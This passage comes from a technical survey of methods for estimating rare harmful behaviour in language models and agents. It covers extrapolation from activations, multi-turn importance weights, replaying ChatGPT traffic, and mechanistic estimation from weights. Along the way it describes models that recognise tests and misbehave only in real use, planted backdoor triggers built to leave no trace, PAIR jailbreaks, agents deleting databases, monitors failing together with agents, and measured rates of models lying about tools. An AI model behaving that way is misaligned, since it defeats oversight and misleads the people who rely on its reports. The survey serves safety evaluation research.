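The ranking flips because the two methods make different kinds of mistake. Suppose one estimator is always 100 times too high, while another is exactly right for 98 tokens out of 100 and 10,000 times too low for the other two. The symmetric loss is about 16 for the first and 4 for the second. The Itakura–Saito loss is 3.6 for the first and 200 for the second, because it grows only with the logarithm of an overestimate but in proportion to an underestimate. QLD mostly overestimates. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the true values but are more spread out, and some are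 far too low. Its hexadecimal estimates alone make up 93% of its total Itakura–Saito loss on the two-layer model.

QLD overestimates most for the rarest tokens, where GA-AMLS has its clearest advantage. For tokens with about 5 to 20 hits among the 4.3 billion reference prompts, the symmetric loss was about 18 for GA-AMLS at every depth and between 95 and 139 for QLD. For tokens with at least 2,000 hits, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missing a danger might still prefer QLD for the rarest tokens, even though its estimates will probably be much too high.

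### When the fit is wrong

Running GA-AMLS again doesn't correct its errors, which fall on the same tokens each time. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimate five times for each of 264 targets, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the logarithm of the error. They attribute the worst underestimates to a mismatch between the fitted distribution and the real activations. Poor mixing of the random moves doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors, since in the runs they examined the margin lost most of its correlation with earlier values within tens of moves.

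They tested this on the two-layer model with twelve tokens from each of three prompt distributions, counting estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. On the hexadecimal prompts, none of the twelve estimates was that low with three degrees of freedom, compared with one with five, six with ten and eleven with a normal distribution. The number of degrees of freedom made little difference on the other two prompt distributions. But this count excludes overestimates, which a wider fitted distribution makes more likely. If the scale stays at 1, as in the paper's pseudocode, fewer degrees of freedom widen the whole distribution as well as its tails. The variance is 5/3 with five degrees of freedom and 3 with three, while whitened activations have a variance of 1.

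Treating the coordinates as independent causes another mismatch. Under the fitted distribution, each coordinate exceeds 8 with probability about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Along a direction that mixes all 512 coordinates equally, the probability is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸, because independent coordinates are rarely large together. Many different matrices whiten the data equally well, and each gives different coordinates, so the estimate depends partly on an arbitrary choice. A joint t distribution, in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together, gives the same probabilities in every direction. When Parulekar and Liu tried one, the number of severe underestimates on the hexadecimal prompts fell from one to zero, which is too small a change to show much.

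Parulekar and Liu chose their distribution using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are common enough to count directly. Anyone applying the method to a rarer event would have to assume the same choice still works.

### Activations that no prompt produces

A continuous distribution also gives some probability to activations that the model never produces. Suppose an earlier layer keeps one whitened coordinate below 6, and the model outputs t only when that coordinate exceeds 8. The true probability of t is zero, but the fitted distribution gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. QLD can make the same kind of mistake when it combines a from one prompt with b from another.

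Parulekar and Liu reduce the problem by fitting their distribution to activations from real prompts, so most samples are close to real activations. But the estimate depends on the tail, where there are few real activations or none. One could check a suspicious activation by searching for a prompt that produces it, but activation extrapolation is supposed to avoid that kind of search, and a failed search wouldn't prove that no such prompt exists.

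All the evidence also comes from models with at most four layers and 512-dimensional activations. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their distribution is adequate at modern scale. In a wider model with 4,096-dimensional activations, 65,536 prompts would provide only 16 samples per dimension instead of 128, so whitening the activations as accurately would take about eight times as many prompts. The effect of depth is harder to judge, because QLD's average loss in Wu and Hilton's scoring rose from 1.70 with one layer to 2.16 with four, but its symmetric loss in Parulekar and Liu's scoring fell from 67 to 47.

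These are all problems with the fit, and they can get worse gradually. More prompts make the whitening more accurate, fitting a different distribution can change the tail, and tokens common enough to count give some idea of the error. None of this helps with a judged response, because it has no acceptance region in the space of final activations.

It is more practical to keep the method and replace the behaviour with an event that a single activation determines. An alternative is to fit a distribution to everything the model stores about a prompt, which determines the whole response at temperature 0. For the four-layer model and a 30-token prompt, that is about 120,000 numbers, nearly twice the number of sample prompts. Each of the 36 million moves would also require generating and judging a complete response.

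### A revealing first token

Suppose that harmful answers from a chat model usually start with "Sure" and refusals usually start with "I". QLD or GA-AMLS could estimate how often "Sure" is the top-ranked first token. This is the same kind of event as in the benchmark, with more realistic prompts. The connection to the behaviour is

P(harmful) = P(Sure) · P(harmful given Sure) + P(other) · P(harmful given other),

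where "other" covers every other first token. If "Sure" comes first on one prompt in a million and half of those responses are harmful, they contribute 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the total. If one in 100,000 of the remaining responses is also harmful, those contribute 10⁻⁵, which is twenty times as much. The first token is therefore a good stand-in only if harmful responses with other openings are even rarer than "Sure".

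The probability of harm given "Sure" is also difficult to estimate this way. GA-AMLS produces final activations without prompts, and the model cannot continue a response from a final activation alone. One could add "Sure" after ordinary prompts and let the model continue, but it might respond differently on the rare prompts where it would have chosen "Sure" itself.

If the model samples its first token, extrapolation may not be necessary. For every prompt, the model computes the exact probability that its response will start with "Sure". Averaging these values over a few thousand prompts can measure an overall probability of 10⁻⁸, as long as a few unusual prompts don't account for most of that probability.

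### A linear probe for a trait

A linear probe for a trait such as deception computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and fires when the sum passes a cut-off. The activations that make it fire all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so its acceptance region is even simpler than a token's.

Standard QLD does not benefit from this simplicity. It uses the direction of the shortest whitened vector that triggers the event, and when there is only one boundary, that vector is perpendicular to the boundary. The part a alone then determines whether the event occurs, so QLD gives the same answer as naive sampling. To improve on naive sampling, one would have to choose a different direction or use GA-AMLS with the probe's sum as the score.

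Either way, the result is the probability that the probe fires at a chosen point, such as the end of the prompt. Converting this to the probability of the behaviour requires the probe's error rates, and for a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁷, false alarms can far outnumber real cases, as they do for a judge. Extrapolation makes this worse because it depends on extreme activations, which the probe's training examples may not include. The weighted sum might track deception over its usual range but something else at very high values.

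At the end of the prompt, the probe also has to predict something the model hasn't done yet. There is some evidence that activations contain the necessary information. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* cites Wang and colleagues (2026) for the finding that a model's internal representations can predict the safety of its eventual response from very early in the text. The paper's own test on toxic stories also supports this. Compared with naive sampling, the method was about twice as efficient when guided by activations from the better layers, and five to six times less efficient when it grouped partial stories at random.

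Early activations therefore carry some information about how a story will end, but we can't infer much from a twofold gain about how often a probe would be wrong. Poorly chosen groups only make the weighted ensemble estimate noisier, whereas mistakes by a probe that defines the event change the probability being estimated.

### A learned representation of the event

A more ambitious stand-in is a network trained to recognise the whole behaviour. It would read the model's activations, or the full response, and give a score that should pass a cut-off exactly when the behaviour occurs. One would then estimate how often the score passes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that this frequency equals the probability of the behaviour only if the cut-off separates responses that show the behaviour from those that don't across all the relevant possibilities.

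The same paper argues that training such a network is a rare-event problem, because ordinary responses contain so few examples of the behaviour. For a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁷, collecting a hundred natural examples takes about a billion responses. By then, counting those examples would give the probability to within about 10%. Examples from a steered model are easier to collect, but the network might learn to recognise the effects of steering instead of the behaviour.

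Eshra and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, possibly a different one, as an example of learned representations that isolate rare events. They put GA-AMLS in the same category, although it scores a model's existing activations by the target margin and doesn't learn a representation of the event. Elsewhere they describe both methods as using representations or activations to guide the estimation. This is much less demanding, because a separate judge can still decide what counts as the behaviour. A representation that replaces the judge must produce false alarms less often than the behaviour occurs.

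## What do multi-turn conversations and agents add?

In a conversation, the user's next message depends on what the model has just written. An agent, a language model that can use software tools, also acts on its environment, and the results become part of its next input. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes one step of this process, in which the model reads the history and writes text that a surrounding program turns into an action. If the action calls a tool, the tool returns a result and may also change the environment, for example by deleting a file.

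The random object is now the whole interaction, including every user message, model response and tool result. The target behaviour can depend on any part of it. For example, deleting a folder may do no harm if the agent backed it up ten steps earlier. The input distribution also has to cover user messages and tool results at every later step, as well as the opening prompt, so something must simulate the user and the tools.

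### Importance weights for a conversation

The untested estimator that Angell and colleagues propose for conversations needs a user simulator, a model that writes the next user message given the conversation so far. The first message c₁ comes from the input distribution D, the steered proposal q writes response x₁, the simulator writes c₂, and so on. A conversation that shows the target behaviour gets the weight

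w = ∏ p(x_t | c₁, x₁, … c_t) / q(x_t | c₁, x₁, … c_t), taken over all turns t,

and any other conversation gets zero, as before.

The user's messages have no factors of their own in this weight. Angell and colleagues don't spell out the reason, but it follows from the probability of the whole conversation under the original model:

D(c₁) · p(x₁ | c₁) · p_user(c₂ | c₁, x₁) · p(x₂ | c₁, x₁, c₂) · …

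Under the proposal, the probability is the same except that q replaces p. Dividing one by the other cancels D(c₁) and every user term. Their formula covers only user turns, but tool results also cancel if a tool responds to the same history of actions in the same way whichever model took them. This is useful because nobody could calculate the probability that a web search returns a particular page.

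The user probabilities cancel only if the same simulator generates the user turns under both distributions. If someone made the simulated users more hostile to find failures faster, the weight would have to include the ratio of the two user probabilities.

The weights also don't correct errors in the simulator. Suppose a model gives in only when a user makes the same request for the fifth time. If 1 in 1,000 real users is that persistent but only 1 in 100,000 simulated users is, the estimate will be 100 times too low, however many conversations we sample.

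### Twenty turns

Weights that grow over the tokens of one response keep growing over a conversation. If the mismatch between the ideal and actual proposals is 1 nat per turn, it adds up to 20 nats over 20 turns, and Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule gives a sample size of about 5 × 10⁸ complete conversations. For a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁶, this proposal needs more samples than naive sampling once the conversation reaches 14 turns. An agent that makes 200 tool calls reaches the same 20 nats with a mismatch of 0.1 nats per call.

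One way to limit the growth is to steer a single turn, chosen at random, and let the original model write the others. If r_t is the ratio q/p for the response at turn t, a conversation's weight is 1 divided by the average of r_t over the 20 turns. Choosing the turn at random adds at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, to the mismatch. If steering the right turn would leave a total mismatch of 1 nat, steering a random one leaves at most 4 nats, and the rule gives about 55 samples. But if a failure requires unlikely choices at several turns, steering one turn is not enough, and the compounding problem remains.

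### Splitting between turns

Splitting avoids these weights. Weighted ensemble sampling, for example, could put its checkpoints at the ends of turns and copy whole conversations instead of partial responses. A conversation can be copied as text, but copying an agent's run also requires copying its environment. That is feasible for files on an isolated machine, but not for a live website or a payment that has already gone through.

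The score has to rise before the behaviour occurs. Suppose an agent deletes a company's main database in one run in 100 million. It might first gain administrator rights in one run in 1,000, then open the database in one of every 100 such runs, and then delete it in one of every 1,000 of those. Each step is common enough to estimate separately. But if the agent issues the delete command without earlier signs, all runs look alike until that turn, so there is no basis for choosing which to copy.

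*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* derives a variance formula that makes this precise. The variance comes from how much the chance of eventually showing the behaviour changes between checkpoints, and from how much that chance differs among members of the same group. If the chance jumps from almost zero to one in a single turn, the change between checkpoints alone contributes about as much variance as naive sampling has.

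A score can also fail because it measures only what has already happened. In the paper's test on toxic stories, grouping partial stories by the judge's score alone took about 2.6 times as many samples as naive sampling.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) seem to have run the closest test on conversations, in *SCARCE*. They used PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly revises a request to get another to comply. Their data contained a 20-turn dialogue with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 2,016 requests, about half of them harmless. The splitting score was a response's position along one direction in the activations of the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B. Since a high score isn't quite the same as a jailbreak, they corrected the result using labelled examples. Over five turns, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain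 by about 28%.

At a given turn, between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded. The behaviour was rare in this test only because Wang and colleagues multiplied these rates by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in 1,000. They estimated the probability of a violation at a particular turn, which doesn't determine the probability for a whole conversation. If 10% of conversations contain a violation at any given turn, the share with at least one violation in 20 turns is 10% when the same conversations fail every time and 88% when the turns are independent.

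Other researchers have looked for upper bounds on the risk of a whole conversation. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk from agents that act in sequence, describes two approaches. The first, naive sampling, draws conversations from a specified distribution and calculates a confidence interval from the number of catastrophic responses. Bounding a risk below 10⁻⁶ this way would take about three million conversations without a failure. The second combines lower bounds on the safety of each turn. To keep the risk over 20 turns below 10⁻⁶, the chance of failure at each turn would have to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ in every safe state the conversation could be in.

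As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rare-event estimate for runs of a real tool-using agent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* is motivated by agents that delete databases or leak data, but its experiments use text generated by GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoids simulating users by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep only the conversation up to that point. The model awaiting release then writes the next response. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of responses it flags for each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real traffic.

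The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers froze the main GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table gives the number of flagged responses per 100,000 for six of the 20 categories.

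| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

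Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but the one for the browser trick was 21 times too low. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. It was right about 12 of 13 such changes in the kinds of disallowed content where a comparison was possible, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right about 7. The simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

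Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real service. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The method can measure rates down to about one in 100,000. The forecast for extremist content corresponds to only about two flagged responses if it used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers calculated a detection threshold of 2.86 per 100,000, assuming that their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. They acknowledge that simulating a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

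Each replay also covers only one new response. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but the graders looked only at the final response, and the behaviours were common enough to measure by counting. The result may not hold for failures that build up over many turns.

For agents, the tools have to be simulated too, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being predicted. The team tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. A language model simulated the tools and could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. When GPT-5.4 judged which runs were real, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator could not consult these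 sources, the figure was 11.6%.

This is good evidence that typical runs are realistic, but rare behaviours may depend on rare tool results. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. If a simulator never produced an error that occurs in one in 100,000 real runs, the comparison would hardly change, but the estimate would leave out every failure that this error causes.

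### Could importance sampling extend the replays?

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations that are likely to go wrong and weighting the results to correct for it. This is easy with a fixed pool. Suppose a quick classifier marks 1% of the conversations as risky, and half of the replays come from that 1%. Each risky conversation then has a weight of 0.02 and each of the others 1.98. If all the failures are in the risky group, they appear 50 times as often as under uniform sampling. If some are in the other group, the estimate is still unbiased, but those failures appear about half as often.

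A steered copy of the new model could also write the responses, each with its own importance weight. Multiplying the two weights gives an unbiased estimate of the overall probability from one response per conversation, without needing an accurate measurement of each conversation's query risk. The combination would cover both rare prompts and rare responses to ordinary prompts. It requires access to the model's parameters, which OpenAI has for its own models.

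However, a pool of one million conversations probably doesn't contain a trigger that users send once in ten million conversations. Old conversations also give a new model few chances to misuse abilities that its predecessor lacked. And at these lower rates, the grader's false alarms could outnumber the real cases.

People outside the company can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a weaker substitute for private data. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

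### When the model recognises the test

All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a simulation as in real use. Suppose it misbehaves with probability r in situations it treats as real and never in situations it treats as tests. If it treats a share a of the simulated cases as tests, the expected estimate is (1 − a) · r. Importance weights don't remove this bias, because they correct only for steering the model, not for the difference between the simulation and real use.

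To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave complete interactions to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The method comes from *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025). The model classified between 98.9% and 100% of the interactions from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, and 5.38% of those from real traffic. The rate for simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the real-traffic rate, so at most about 14%.

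In the worst case, a model would misbehave only in situations it believes are real, and would recognise tests as well as the detector did. A traditional evaluation with 98.9% recognition would then underestimate its rate of misbehaviour about 86-fold, and a replay with 14% recognition would underestimate it by about 9%.

But the detector had the whole interaction as input and instructions to look for tests, so its results don't show whether GPT-5.2 recognised a test while responding. A monitor that read GPT-5.2's reasoning found explicit mentions of being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses in alignment evaluations and 0.018% of responses in real traffic. These rates may understate how often GPT-5.2 recognised a test, since a model could do so without writing it down.

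How often a model recognises a test on average is also a poor guide to rare behaviour, because the few situations that would provoke the behaviour, such as an unguarded password and an easy way to use it, may be the ones that look most like a test. Longer simulations also give the model more chances to recognise the test. If each simulated turn has a 2% chance of containing a giveaway, about a third of 20-turn conversations will contain at least one.

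### Agents that fail together

If m interactions are independent and each fails with probability P, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − P)^m. This formula can be badly wrong for agents that share messages, files or memory, because one agent's failure can cause another's.

Suppose 1,000 agents work on a project and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking another company's systems. If they act independently, about one project in 1,000 will have an attack, almost always by a single agent. If all of them attack whenever one does, one project in a million will have an attack, by all 1,000 agents. The average number of attackers per project is 0.001 in both cases, so an estimate of one agent's chance of attacking can't distinguish them.

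Testing agents one at a time can also give the wrong probability for each agent, because it leaves out messages from other agents, which are part of each agent's input distribution. An agent that almost never attacks when tested alone might attack half the time after a message from another agent that has already started attacking.

Testing many agents also reveals less when their outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes of any two agents have correlation ρ, then n agents give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about two for 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.5. Each independent trial is then a run of the whole group, so showing that a joint failure occurs in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million group runs with no joint failure.

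Safeguards have the same problem. An agent and the monitor that checks its actions, each failing once in 10,000 cases, will both fail once in 100 million if their failures are independent, but could both fail once in 10,000 if the same inputs defeat both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that if a system fails only when all its parts fail, and nothing is assumed about how those failures are related, testing the parts separately gains nothing over testing the whole system as a black box.

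## What if neither searching nor fitting shows any sign of the behaviour?

Every method so far needs some trace of the behaviour: a gradient that points towards it, a score that rises before it happens, or a tail that reaches it. But a model can misbehave on rare inputs without showing any trace of this on other inputs.

Suppose a model outputs the target token only when three particular tokens appear at three particular positions in the prompt. Each token has probability 1/1,000 and the positions are independent, so the true probability of that output is 10⁻⁹. On every other prompt, the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token follows a normal distribution with mean −20 and standard deviation 2. This distribution is the same whether the prompt contains none, one or two of the three tokens.

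One hidden neuron is enough to build this. Let a, b and c each be 1 if the corresponding token is present and 0 if not. The neuron computes

max(0, a + b + c − 2.5)

and the network adds 100 times the result to the margin. With all three tokens in place, the neuron outputs 0.5 and lifts the margin from about −20 to about 30. With two or fewer, it outputs exactly zero.

A sample of 65,536 prompts will almost certainly miss the trigger. Its margins then look normally distributed, with zero ten standard deviations above their mean. A normal fit therefore gives about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, which is about 10¹⁴ times too low. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale gives about 9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 90,000 times too high. Both estimates reflect the choice of curve, not the trigger. QLD and GA-AMLS use 512 numbers per prompt instead of one, but the neuron is inactive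 on every sampled prompt.

Larger samples only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. A sample of ten million prompts would still miss the trigger 99% of the time, and the normal fit would then give 8 × 10⁻²⁴ again. Counting hits is less misleading, because zero hits in ten million prompts only puts P below about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is true.

Searching over prompts doesn't help either. The neuron's gradient is zero unless all three tokens are present, so ITGIS and MHIS would be guided only by other things that affect the margin. Splitting would keep the prompts with the highest margins, but these are no more likely than others to contain two of the tokens, so its random moves would find the trigger no faster than naive sampling does.

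Real triggers may not be all-or-nothing. If a network reacts slightly to two of the trigger's tokens, a search could use that reaction as a guide. But someone who planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger added during training, would have strong reason to avoid such partial reactions.

In Wu and Hilton's SHA-256 example, the hash begins with thirty zero bits with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is almost the same as the probability for the three tokens, and 65,536 samples would almost certainly contain no hits for either. Treating the unexplained part as random works for the hash because its output has no exploitable pattern, but it fails for the trigger because one neuron creates a very specific pattern.

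Anyone who read that neuron's weights could get the right answer without running the model. The neuron needs three tokens, the input distribution gives each a probability of 10⁻³, and the product is 10⁻⁹.

### Working from the weights

Mechanistic estimation tries to do this in general by computing an expected output or a probability from a network's weights and input distribution, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested, so the sample average is 1. If an analysis of the weights had suggested an average of 0, a mechanistic estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1 and keep 0 for all the rest until it had a structural reason to change them. By the same rule, a hundred harmless responses are no evidence about unchecked responses.

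The gain comes from breaking a rare event into more common ones. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe detector that fires only if three conditions hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, about three million samples, a million per condition, are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whose product is 10⁻¹⁸. Naive sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples. Each condition would occur only about once in its million samples, so the estimate would be rough, but still far better than a count of zero from naive sampling.

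Assuming independence is risky, though. In his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), Gabriel Wu (of Wu and Hilton) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids this way. Treating all 27 constraints as independent gives 0.00003 grids. Starting with the nine small squares already valid, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

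### Wide random networks

The most developed method of this kind is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026). This is a different Wu from the earlier paper, though Hilton is an author of both. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a network without attention. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function, such as max(0, z), to each number. The team draws the weights at random, holds them fixed, and estimates that network's average output when its inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

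Their method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution's shape. The first-order ones are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The version that stops at second order works like this:

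1. Start with the inputs, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Pass through the weight matrix W. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, both exactly.
3. Pass through the function. Treat each neuron's input as normal and calculate the mean and variance of its output with a one-dimensional integral. For each pair of neurons, multiply the covariance of their inputs by the function's average slope at each neuron.
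4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, then apply the last weight matrix and report the means.

If two neurons have inputs with mean 0, variance 2 and covariance 0.1, the slope of max(0, z) is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the outputs have a covariance of about 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The exact formula is an infinite series in powers of the input covariance, and the next term adds only 0.0004. The terms shrink quickly because two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, with a typical covariance of about one over the square root of the width.

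Tracking higher orders gives more accurate answers but takes more computation. At a width of 256, there are nearly 17 million third-order cumulants, but Wu and colleagues found a compact representation that cuts the running time by about a factor of the width. They proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error target, sampling needs more compute than this version by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial functions, but the experiments mostly used max(0, z).

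With two hidden layers and a width of 256, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers at that width, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The team conjectures that the method's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest order tracked. Sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

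To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last max(0, z) with a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average became a probability. The third-order version of their method took about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times below 1/5,695. Naive sampling would need roughly six million samples to match that accuracy. The method outperformed all the baselines until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695.

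However, these rare events are easy to estimate. Each neuron in a wide random network adds up hundreds of small, weakly related contributions, so its input is close to normal and a few cumulants describe any departure from normal well. The three-token neuron adds up only three contributions, each nearly always zero. Their sum has a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of about 0.055, so the neuron's threshold of 2.5 lies about 46 standard deviations away. The second-order method would put the chance of crossing it below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. Correcting for the third cumulant would multiply that by a few hundred thousand, which makes no practical difference. So besides reading the weights, the estimator has to detect that this neuron combines three yes-or-no features and handle them separately.

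### From random weights to trained ones

Such a neuron would come from training, and mechanistic methods for trained networks are still at an early stage. As a small step towards them, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradients of the mechanistic estimate instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights and training had made the weights less random.

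ARC has also worked on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and gradient descent trains the second. *Competing with sampling* explains that cumulant propagation probably fails here because it keeps only the low-order cumulants. These need not be the largest, so dropping the rest could remove most of the answer. The estimator would instead receive coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial, which ARC believes another algorithm could learn during training. Computing an estimate from these coefficients requires summing an infinite series, and in 2025 ARC had only partly worked out how to do that efficiently.

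Gabriel Wu's thesis includes a result on a small recurrent network whose weights were all trained to perform a toy task. He used an estimate based on the network's structure to improve its accuracy, and this often worked better than the standard training loss. However, the result concerns accuracy on a toy task rather than a rare event.

In the 2026 overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of structure in weights, and wrote that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC's other published successes also involve random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers random logic formulas, random matrices and the overlap of randomly oriented half-spaces.

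*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes that also uses random MLPs. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard". In late September 2026, none of the post summaries on ARC's website announced a method for trained language models.

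### What else a language model adds

No published work extends cumulant propagation to attention. The method handles multiplication by fixed weights and functions applied to one number at a time. Attention also multiplies activations by other activations and divides by a sum that involves every earlier position. The average of a product of two activations depends on their covariance, and the average of a product of three depends on third-order cumulants, so each attention layer requires higher-order cumulants from the layers before it. *Competing with sampling* lists random transformers as an open question.

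The prompts are also a problem, because natural text has no formula, whereas standard normal inputs have known cumulants. If prompts come from a prompt model, the estimator has to analyse that network as well, including the step that turns probabilities into discrete tokens. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests learning about the data from samples while analysing the model mechanistically. It argues that training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised the world's data in this way.

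In the simplest case, the input is a single normal variable with an unknown mean. Estimating the mean from samples and then calculating the model's average output over the fitted distribution gives a smaller error than running the model on the same samples. ARC had spent very little time on more realistic cases. For a rare trigger, the samples would also have to show how often the trigger's parts occur together, and three tokens that each appear once in a thousand prompts may never appear together in the sample.

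Sampling makes the network effectively deeper. One can treat the random numbers that choose each token as extra inputs, which makes the model deterministic, but each token then feeds into the calculation of the next. A 32-layer model that writes 500 tokens becomes a network about 16,000 layers deep. At a width of 4,096, the ratio of depth to width (L/n) is about 4, so the conjectured error would grow with each extra order instead of shrinking. The conjecture is about random MLPs, so it is only a rough guide here. The model also reuses the same weights at every token, and ARC expects random recurrent networks, which reuse weights in a similar way, to be much harder than random MLPs for that reason.

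Finally, the judge that reads the model's output is also a trained network. An estimator would have to follow the response through the judge too, and its estimate would include the judge's false alarms. The example of three independent conditions assumes someone has already found a simple rule inside the judge, but there is no known way to find one in a language model.

Of the five additions, there are partial results for trained weights in very small settings, and methods exist for the text distribution in simple textbook cases. The other three, attention, sampled tokens and the judge, have no working mechanistic method.

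### The case for looking inside

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI in October 2025, Hilton argues that internals may be necessary however hard they are to use. His example is a model that infers the current year from each prompt and behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To catch this without internals, testers would have to write a prompt that the model takes to be from 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles might not be enough, because a capable model could detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president.

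With a good estimator, testers could randomise the details they can't guess, and only some of the resulting prompts would need to be convincing. Suppose there are three such details, and a random choice of each is convincing one time in a thousand. Then one prompt in a billion would trigger the bad behaviour, which is too rare to find by running prompts. But if three neurons each detect whether one detail is convincing, and the weights show that all three firing together leads to the bad behaviour, the estimator can flag the danger without a single convincing prompt. This case has the same structure as the three-token trigger, but it involves the kind of behaviour people worry about.

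Hilton concedes that methods based on searching for inputs are still ahead in practice and that trained models will be much harder than random ones. His longer-term hope rests on ARC's matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any network, some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as random sampling with the same compute, if given a short explanation of the network's structure. The argument is that sampling searches blindly, and knowing the structure should never make a search worse.

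Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough to catch a rare trigger. With 65,536 samples and a true probability of 10⁻⁹, naive sampling has an expected squared error of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, so it would count as matching sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would have to use structure so well that it would far outperform sampling on trained ones. Nobody has yet shown this for a trained language model.

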